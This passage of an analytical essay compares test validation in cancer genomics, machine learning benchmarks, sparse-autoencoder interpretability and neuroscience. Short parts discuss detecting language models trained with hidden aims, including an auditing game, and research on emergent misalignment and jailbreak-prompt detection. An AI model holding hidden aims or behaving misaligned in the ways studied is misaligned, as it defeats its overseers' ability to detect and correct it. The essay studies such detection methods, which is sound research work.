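- For cisplatin, the gene list was off by one row in a table. After correcting for this, the statisticians could match 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were ones that the Duke paper had singled out as biologically interesting, and two of them were not even on the chip that had produced the data.
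- For pemetrexed, the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed, so if the method worked at all, it would recommend the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.
- For cyclophosphamide, sensitivity in a dish means little, because the body has to convert the drug into its active form. Duke's collaborators had reported an accuracy score of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The statisticians' closest reconstruction scored 0.35.
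- For temozolomide, the published figure was identical to the earlier one for cisplatin.

When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance. They argue that simple mistakes are the most common kind and that poor documentation hides them. A doctor who knows that a high level of one protein is a bad sign may notice a reversed label, but nobody has such intuitions about a formula with 50 genes. They also cite a survey in which 10 of 18 gene-expression papers from *Nature Genetics* did not give enough information to reproduce the results.

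### The trials and the collapse

Duke had meanwhile opened three trials that used the tests to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer, and 127 people enrolled. *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, describes how the trials continued for so long despite the criticism. In 2007 *Nature Medicine* printed a letter from the two statisticians with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who dismissed most of the errors as clerical. The journal and two others rejected further letters. Duke's leaders thought the dispute was about obscure methodology.

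In September 2009 the statisticians published their full paper, which warned that the trials might be endangering patients. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) also raised concerns, and Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the work. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke evidence that all the validation samples in a newly posted dataset were mislabelled. Nevins asked the university to withhold the evidence from the reviewers, and the university agreed, fearing it would bias them. The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings, but still called the approach "viable and likely to succeed". Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

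The NCI then realised that it was partly funding one of the trials. It demanded the data and code for the cisplatin test and could not reproduce the results. In July 2010 *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter, reported that Potti had misstated his credentials, and Duke suspended the trials again. A Duke statistician found that the data supplied to the NCI differed from the original measurements. The test predicted the incorrect values but had no association with the real ones. Duke ended the trials, Potti resigned in November 2010, and the retractions began.

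Five years later, the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) reported that federal investigators had found Potti guilty of research misconduct. According to the investigators, he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients and switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples. A grant application had claimed that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) counted more than ten retractions.

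This case is unusual because data were falsified, but the two statisticians showed that the tests were unfit for patients without having to prove misconduct. Doing so took the data and a great deal of time. Few others had checked the work. Duke later contacted 162 co-authors of Potti's papers, and the Institute of Medicine reports that none of them had asked questions or called for a retraction before then.

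### Locking the test

The Institute of Medicine wrote its report in response to the Duke case, and its central rule is that developers should lock a test before validating it. They record the gene list, the formula and the cut-off between high and low, and then don't change them. They try the locked test on samples not used to build it, preferably predicting the patients' outcomes before learning them. A clinical laboratory validates the test again before doctors use it in a trial. Anyone who changes the test after that has to go back to the validation stage. The Institute also asks developers to make their data and code available, so that outsiders don't have to work backwards from the figures.

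Locking the test matters because any adjustment made after seeing the results turns the validation patients into training patients. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated versions of a worthless test on the same 100 patients and keeps the best, that version will appear to be right about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

Duke used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so no single fixed test could have produced the published results. Nevins described the follow-up study as a blind validation, but some of its co-authors said it had never been blind. Duke had checked the cisplatin test only on ovarian cancer before using it to choose treatment for people with lung cancer.

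### Two signatures that entered medicine

The developers of MammaPrint, a test for early breast cancer, searched about 25,000 genes for the 70 it uses, according to *MammaPrint guides treatment decisions in breast Cancer*. *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures* reports that they used 78 tumours. With so many genes and so few tumours, the test could easily have been overfitted, and as one would expect, it did less well in an outside group of patients than in the original Dutch ones. But *A systems approach to clinical oncology* notes that it still predicted the spread of cancer better than two standard clinical guides.

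Its main rival, Oncotype DX, combines 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes into a score from 0 to 100. Researchers first tested it on stored samples from older trials. *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays* reports that chemotherapy cut the ten-year rate of distant recurrence (cancer returning elsewhere in the body) by 27.6 percentage points in women with high scores but brought little or no benefit to those with low scores.

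Two large trials then tested these signatures on new patients. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reported on TAILORx, which enrolled 10,273 women whose cancer was sensitive to hormones and had not reached the lymph nodes. Women with Oncotype DX scores of 10 or less received hormone therapy alone, and those with scores above 25 also received chemotherapy. The trial randomly assigned the 6,711 women with scores in between to hormone therapy alone or hormone therapy with chemotherapy.

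MINDACT enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries and assessed each one's risk twice, with MammaPrint and with clinical criteria such as tumour size. Women had chemotherapy if both assessments gave a high risk and went without it if both gave a low risk. If the assessments disagreed, the trial randomly assigned which one the doctors would follow. The most important group was the 1,497 women with a high clinical risk but a low MammaPrint risk, whom doctors would normally have given chemotherapy.

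The organisers had decided in advance that, among women in this group who went without chemotherapy, the share alive and free of distant metastases after five years had to be clearly above 92%. It was 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.5% to 96.2%. Cardoso, van't Veer and colleagues (2016), in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decision*, concluded that about 46% of women at high clinical risk might not need chemotherapy. *MINDACT* (2016), a statement from the trial's organiser, EORTC, put the share of all women in the trial who could avoid it at 14%, which is lower partly because many of them were not at high clinical risk.

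*70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van ’t Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer follow-up of the women. The table shows these results and the nine-year TAILORx results from *What Is Known about Breast Cancer in Young Women?*

| Group | No distant spread, without chemotherapy | No distant spread, with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, middle scores, 9 years | 94.5% | 95.0% |
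| MINDACT, high clinical and low MammaPrint risk, 8 years | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| The same, hormone-sensitive cancer, aged 50 or under | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| The same, hormone-sensitive cancer, over 50 | 90.0% | 90.2% |

The MINDACT figures also count deaths from any cause, so the two trials are not directly comparable.

Chemotherapy seems to add very little for most older women in these groups, though MINDACT did not show that it adds nothing. The overall difference of 2.6 percentage points means that about 38 women would have to undergo chemotherapy for one to avoid metastasis or death within eight years. Younger women may benefit more, possibly because chemotherapy suppresses the ovaries. The MINDACT analysis by age was exploratory and its estimate for younger women is imprecise, but *Favorable locoregional control in clinically node-negative hormone-receptor positive breast cancer* notes that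 in TAILORx, too, chemotherapy helped women aged 50 or under with scores from 16 to 25.

TAILORx did not measure the benefit of chemotherapy for women with low or high scores, because it did not randomly assign their treatment. It therefore cannot show on its own that women with high scores benefit more than the others. The evidence for that comes from the older stored samples. Neither trial shows that the genes in a signature cause cancer to spread.

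MammaPrint and Oncotype DX differed from Duke's tests in that they were fixed formulas that could fail on new patients. TAILORx used different score bands from earlier studies, but its organisers had to choose them before they could assign treatments. The trials also measured whether women's cancer spread, which matters to patients and is hard to reinterpret afterwards. A good biological story did not distinguish the tests, since Duke's cisplatin test had one, based on genes that did not belong in it. Both groups also had commercial interests. Some Duke researchers had patents on their tests or ties to companies set up to sell them, and a MINDACT author worked for Agendia, which sells MammaPrint.

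Regulators can enforce some of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared MammaPrint. The agency told Duke in 2009 that its tests needed a special exemption before doctors could use them in the trials, but Duke never obtained one. The Institute of Medicine thinks an FDA review would probably have exposed the problems.

### A locked test for interpretability

Interpretability researchers could apply the same rule to, for example, a detector of hidden aims in language models. The developers would publish the detector with its code and threshold and stop adjusting it. Another group would train some models with hidden aims and some without, and run the detector once on each model without revealing which were which. Each model would count as one patient, however many prompts it answered. If the detector were right about 18 of 20 models, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere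 from 68% to 99%. If it were right about 180 of 200, the range would be 85% to 94%.

The closest equivalent so far is the auditing game. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The game was blind, but it involved only one model, and the teams could change their methods during it. The successful teams could also use methods other than interpretability, such as searching the training data, so their success doesn't measure how well interpretability tools work.

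A tool validated for one use needs to be validated again for another. The cisplatin test needed new validation when Duke extended it from ovarian to lung cancer. In interpretability, natural-language autoencoders helped with auditing but not with predicting the effect of changing a prompt.

A detector that passes could still be tracking something other than what it is named for, as many cancer signatures tracked growth. If 50 neurons predict when a model is lying, researchers should check whether 50 random neurons from the same model predict this almost as well. The lies in the test might be longer than the true statements, and a large share of the model's neurons might respond to length.

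A test for neural networks is harder to lock than a test for tumours. MammaPrint can measure the same 70 genes in every patient, but a probe fitted to one model's activations generally won't work on a separately trained model. Developers would therefore have to lock the whole procedure for building the probe, including the training examples and the rule for setting the threshold, and apply it unchanged to each new model.

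## Rerunning methods against simple baselines: machine learning and sparse autoencoders

Machine-learning researchers routinely test their models on data held back from training, which Duke failed to do. Many of their published improvements still disappeared when other people reran the methods, usually because the new method had received more care than the old one, but the field advanced anyway. Most interpretability researchers work in machine learning, and in 2025 several teams ran the same kind of comparison on sparse autoencoders, with similar results.

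### One algorithm that looked like two

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, for example by making a simulated cheetah run. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm on this task ten times with identical settings. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance events. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The averages were so far apart that they looked like results from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

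Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will show a large difference by luck, so the p-value shouldn't be taken too literally. But small numbers of runs were normal. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers had reported only their best runs.

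The choice of code mattered too. Henderson's team tested three published implementations of the TRPO algorithm on the cheetah task, using networks of the same size. The implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points, so a new method compared only with the third would have looked like a large improvement.

### What equal tuning did to the gains

Most methods have hyperparameters, settings the researcher picks before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Suppose a method's score varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries 100 settings and reports the best will, on average, report a score 2.5 points above the method's typical one. If the researcher tries only one setting for the older method, the new one will seem 2.5 points better even when the two are equally good.

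In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 settings of each of seven versions on four sets of images, then retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds. None of the newer versions consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original 2014 paper. One of them, WGAN-GP, was much better on photographs of celebrities but much worse on handwritten digits. A "bad" version could outperform a "good" one with enough computing for tuning.

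Metric learning had a longer record of apparent progress. It aims to train a network so that images of the same kind of thing end up close together in its activations, which is useful for searching images or recognising faces. Recent papers often claimed more than twice the accuracy of methods from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 14 methods with the same network, the same tuning effort and ten training runs each. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind.

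| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before any metric learning | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The contrastive method was the best of the 14 on birds. Newer methods scored a few points higher on cars and products, so there was some progress, but far less than a doubling.

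Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the apparent progress in metric learning to a 2016 paper whose version of the old methods used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Later papers mostly copied its low scores instead of rerunning the old methods. One widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger network than its competitors did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on bird images, while the competitors' network scored 41.1%. Most papers also made their analysis circular by measuring accuracy on the test images throughout training and reporting the highest figure.

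Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had the same trouble. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences. It reproduced only seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reproduced 12 of 26 methods. Well-tuned versions of old, simple techniques, such as recommending what similar customers liked, beat eight of the 12. When the team added linear models to the comparison, only one neural method was clearly better, and only on one dataset.

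### Leakage

Scientists in other fields who adopted machine learning often made a different mistake, called leakage, in which a model has access during training or testing to information it won't have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. In another study, images from the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data, so the test did not measure how well the model would do on new patients.

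Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of such errors, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals depend on which fields researchers have checked, so they do not give an overall error rate. The share of affected papers ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of law.

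Kapoor and Narayanan also reran analyses in civil war prediction, where complex models had seemed to do far better than older statistical models. Four papers in leading political science journals had compared the two, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a decades-old technique.

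### A benchmark wears out

Most of those corrections are in the past, but machine-learning researchers continue to find flaws in their own measurements. Many of the recent ones are in benchmarks, the shared tests that developers use to compare models. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real software problems. A model gets a description of each problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

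OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers had weeded out faulty problems. In February 2026, it withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as a test that requires a specific name for a new function when the problem description never mentions it. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose difficult problems to audit. But the flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

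GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the flawed problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and got each to reproduce memorized details of some problems or their solutions. This is leakage on a very large scale, because the solutions were on the public web when the companies gathered their training data.

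OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of that test's problems had errors.

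### Why the field advanced anyway

A benchmark can still rank models correctly after years of reuse. Researchers had long compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones too. If the gains had come from reusing the test, the newest models should have lost their lead. The team thought accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

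That result doesn't guarantee that rankings on coding benchmarks are sound. Every ImageNet classifier was trained on the same photographs, but each AI company gathers its own data, so one model's training data may include more of the benchmark answers than another's.

The ImageNet and metric learning results differ because everyone competing on ImageNet used the same test in the same way, while the network, settings and measure of success varied between metric learning papers. Public code also helped, because Ferrari Dacrema's team could rerun methods only where the researchers had released working code, and could then publish exactly what had gone wrong.

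But larger networks, more data and more computing, rather than corrections, produced most of the improvement in the models, and they helped whether or not a particular paper was right. The mistaken papers often reported real improvements but gave the wrong reason for them. The 2017 metric learning system, for example, was better at finding similar birds, probably because of its stronger network. Someone who only wanted to search photographs could use it without knowing that the explanation was wrong.

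Commercial use then tested the results again, because if a company installs a worse recommender, its customers will buy less. Kapoor and Narayanan note that companies often detect leakage in their products by trying a model out on a small scale, but that scientists who want to learn about civil wars can't do this.

### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

An SAE rebuilds an activation x from dictionary entries with strengths z₁ to zₘ. If x̂ is the result, the standard training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

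‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on strength, which grows with λ. If λ were zero, the SAE could copy the activation, because the SAE has many more entries than x has numbers. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that such an SAE would be faithful but useless for interpretation.

A penalty on strength makes some error unavoidable. Suppose an activation is exactly *a* times one entry of length 1. The SAE then minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *z* is the strength it assigns to that entry. The minimum is at *z* = *a* − λ/2, so the SAE understates the strength by λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many entries can be active rather than how strong they are.

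The objective can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents Paris by adding a "city" pattern and a "French" pattern, which are at right angles and each have strength 1. If the SAE has a separate entry for each pattern, the penalty is 2λ. A single "French city" entry, pointing halfway between the two, rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.4λ. Limiting the number of active entries also favours the merged entry. The SAE may therefore learn the merged entry and leave its "city" entry inactive for Paris, even though the model uses two separate concepts. Researchers call this kind of distortion feature absorption.

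### What is lost in the reconstruction

To measure how much of the model's information an SAE keeps, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and see how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. SAE papers often convert the result into a percentage:

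share of loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activation removed − original loss)

The share of loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 13 when a layer's activations are removed and to 3 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. The share recovered is then 10/11, or 91%, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 3 is a huge deterioration. The score is high because removing a whole layer's activations destroys a model's performance, which makes it a very low standard for comparison.

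Training compute is a more meaningful scale for the loss that an SAE adds. One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small raised the model's loss from about 3.3 to as much as 3.6. An increase of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters, although those were measured on different text. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

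So an SAE's dictionary leaves out a lot that the model uses. Whether that matters depends on what is missing. In an exchange with Bushnaq in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, one researcher accepted that the loss was real and easy to overlook, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. The researcher proposed judging SAEs by what people can do with them.

### Three tests against baselines

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test. They chose a task they expected SAEs to do well, which was to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions. Some prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks.

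The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because it can use all the numbers, it can rely on irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE entries to avoid relying on such differences and to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors using a single SAE entry did not fit the training prompts well. Those using about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar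 prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether a flaw in SAEs caused their negative result. Harmful intent may be a vague mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it. They thought one negative result meant little, but gave SAEs lower priority because several other teams had also got negative results on other tasks.

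*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on more than 100 datasets. It concentrated on difficult conditions where SAEs might have an advantage, such as few training examples, mislabelled examples, or test data from a different source. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with so many datasets, some wins could be due to chance. The team therefore tested whether having SAE probes among the options helps a researcher who picks the most promising probe for each dataset without looking at the test data. Including them did not consistently improve results.

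Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising results repeatedly fooled the team, which had wanted SAEs to win. Each advantage disappeared when the team looked harder for a good baseline. The post also warns that better reconstruction, the usual measure of progress in SAE design, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

The third test was of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in a given concept. A language model graded each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, while strengthening the matching SAE entry averaged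 less than 0.2. SAEs should have had an advantage, because the concepts came from the labels of SAE entries.

*AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept, and the best was the difference in means:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

A new activation that points strongly in the direction w probably contains the concept. This method takes a few lines of code, whereas SAEs can take a lot of compute to train.

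The poor steering result was partly due to the labels. An entry that is active when the input mentions a concept may do little to make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead chose entries by their effect on the output, which improved SAE steering by two to three times and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. But tripling the SAE score on *AxBench* would bring it only to about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

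A few comparisons did favour SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which SAE probes did slightly better than linear ones at detecting misuse of biology, because they could pick up evidence from anywhere in a prompt. But Kantamneni's team showed that another simple kind of probe can do this too.

### Looking for what nobody has named

The main defence of SAEs is that all these tests used them for the wrong task, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher needs to know what to look for, and to have examples of it, to train a probe or calculate a difference in means, but not to train an SAE. When examples of harmful prompts are already available, we should expect a method designed to use them to do better than an SAE.

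During its own test, Smith's team found that one of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless ones included questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so using SAEs had contributed to the linear probes' better results. The team doubted it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni's team found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

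The defence also has more direct support. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for features of texts that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They found about twice as many statistically significant patterns as methods that ask a language model to suggest them, which are a serious baseline, and used far less computing. But these patterns were in the texts, and researchers can use an SAE to find them without learning how the model that supplied the activations works.

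A discovery about a model itself would count for more. In 2025 researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect medical advice, could make it behave badly in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared SAE activity before and after such training. An entry associated with morally dubious characters had become more active, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also reduced the behaviour, using a difference in means instead of an SAE, but their method did not provide a label suggesting what the model had learned.

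The evidence from 2026 is less favourable. If SAEs are for discovery, their dictionaries should contain the concepts present in the model. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. Real activations may have a structure that suits SAEs better. But good reconstruction evidently doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, as the results from SAEs trained on random networks also suggested. In August Karvonen's team found that SAEs did not help predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt. They should have helped if they had revealed what the model's behaviour depended on.

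SAEs could still be a useful source of ideas, even if they miss nine tenths of what is there, as long as someone tests each suggestion by another method and enough of them are good to justify the effort. That is a much smaller claim than the original one, that SAEs would find the concepts a model uses. Researchers have rarely tested whether a simpler tool would suggest equally good ideas. One candidate may be a model's individual neurons, if they are as readable as Cammarata thinks.

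### How close machine learning is as a precedent

Machine learning is arguably the closest reference class for interpretability. Many of the same people work in both fields, publish at the same conferences and get credit more easily for new methods than for careful comparisons. The errors are also the same. Kantamneni's team, like Musgrave's, described advantages that lasted only until someone found a better baseline. Corrections also take little time or money in both fields. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team advised researchers to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only if those failed.

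Machine learning prospered despite a literature full of imaginary gains, mainly because larger models and more data kept improving the scores. This makes the precedent less encouraging for interpretability, which has no clear equivalent to that scaling. Larger SAEs give better reconstructions, but Kantamneni's team doubts that better reconstructions lead to better results on the tasks people care about.

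Machine learning also had scores that directly measured how well a method did its job. A classifier's accuracy shows how well it labels photographs, even if its inventors misunderstand why it works. An SAE has no such score for its main purpose because, as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with. A metric learning paper that wrongly explained its results still left its users with a better image search, but the explanation is what an interpretability paper is meant to provide, so if it is wrong, there may be nothing useful left.

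Researchers can score interpretability methods on practical tasks, as all three tests of SAEs did. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this selects for methods that do well on the task whether or not they produce any understanding. Interpretability methods are at a disadvantage because they have to explain something, while the baselines they compete with do not. The objection is right that a linear probe's better score doesn't explain how a model represents harm. But understanding, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, should help people predict or control a model, so a method that never beats a baseline at either has given little evidence that it provides understanding.

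The comparison therefore works best for tools that detect or steer something. For these, machine learning's record suggests that most claimed improvements over simple methods will shrink when both are tuned equally, and that a few will survive. For claims about how a network produces its behaviour, brain imaging is the closer precedent, because researchers there also had to infer a mechanism from measurements, with no known correct answer to check against.

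## From single neurons to mixtures and back: recordings in brains and networks

Each fMRI voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists who record from neurons one at a time have instead had to ask whether it makes sense to describe a single neuron. Over about 50 years, many of them moved from describing single neurons to describing populations. Interpretability researchers made a similar move in about three years, from neurons to the learned features of sparse autoencoders, and some of them returned to neurons in 2026.

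### Tuned cells and mixed cells

Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond to a bar or an edge at one particular angle. A neuron might fire rapidly for a vertical bar and hardly at all for a horizontal one, a preference neuroscientists call the neuron's tuning. In 1972 Horace Barlow generalized from such findings, proposing that perception depends on a fairly small number of active neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word.

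The theory worked better for early visual areas than for the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead used for planning and short-term memory. Neurons there often respond to odd combinations, such as a certain picture during one task but not another. There also seem to be too few neurons for each to have only one job. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. At one job per neuron, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks.

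In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) proposed a use for these odd neurons. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Depending on the version of the task, the monkeys then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the pictures by looking at them in the right order. The two versions, four possible first pictures and three possible second ones made 24 conditions.

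The team asked how many ways a linear readout, a neuron that only weights its inputs and adds them up, could sort the conditions into "respond" and "don't respond". The more sortings are possible, the higher the dimensionality of the activity the neuron reads. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, dimensionality was close to the maximum. It fell sharply on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although the team could still tell from the activity which pictures the monkeys had seen.

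### What one mixed cell adds

A small example shows why combinations matter. Let *a* be 1 if the first picture was a car and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the monkey is doing the second version of the task. Suppose a readout neuron should respond when exactly one of these is 1, a rule known as XOR. Its inputs come from some cells tuned only to *a* and others tuned only to *b*, and it responds if w₁a + w₂b is above a threshold θ. The weights then have to satisfy four requirements:

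- With neither, no response: 0 ≤ θ
- With *a* alone, a response: w₁ > θ
- With *b* alone, a response: w₂ > θ
- With both, no response: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works. Cells that respond to a sum such as 2*a* + *b* don't help either, because the readout still only adds multiples of *a* and *b*.

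One cell that responds only when both are present, so that its activity is *a* × *b*, solves the problem:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four conditions can be sorted into yes and no in 16 ways. A linear readout can produce 14 of them with tuned cells alone, and all 16 once it has the product cell. The gain grows quickly in larger problems because the number of sortings available to the readout rises exponentially with dimensionality, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains. The 24 conditions in the monkey experiment can be sorted in nearly 17 million ways.

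This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it predicts that an animal will make mistakes when the combination is missing, even if its neurons still carry each ingredient. Recordings in mice support this. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes a task in which mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to know which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, cells carried 86% less information about the XOR of the two cues on error trials than on correct ones. The errors were interspersed with correct trials and took the mice about as long, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. Neither experiment shows that the missing combinations caused the mistakes, because nobody removed the combinations to test the effect.

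According to an essay in The Transmitter, neuroscientists have no single definition of "dimensionality", so the same activity can be high-dimensional by one measure and low-dimensional by another.

### Random mixtures or types of cell

Neuroscientists now widely accept that many neurons are mixed, though how many depends on the brain area and the definition. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found nonlinear mixing more often in monkeys' prefrontal cortex than in their parietal cortex. In the amygdala, *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala* (2019) found only 11 neurons out of 308 that responded to a combination of an image's category and its value without responding to either on its own. Another 51 responded to the combination and also to category, value or both.

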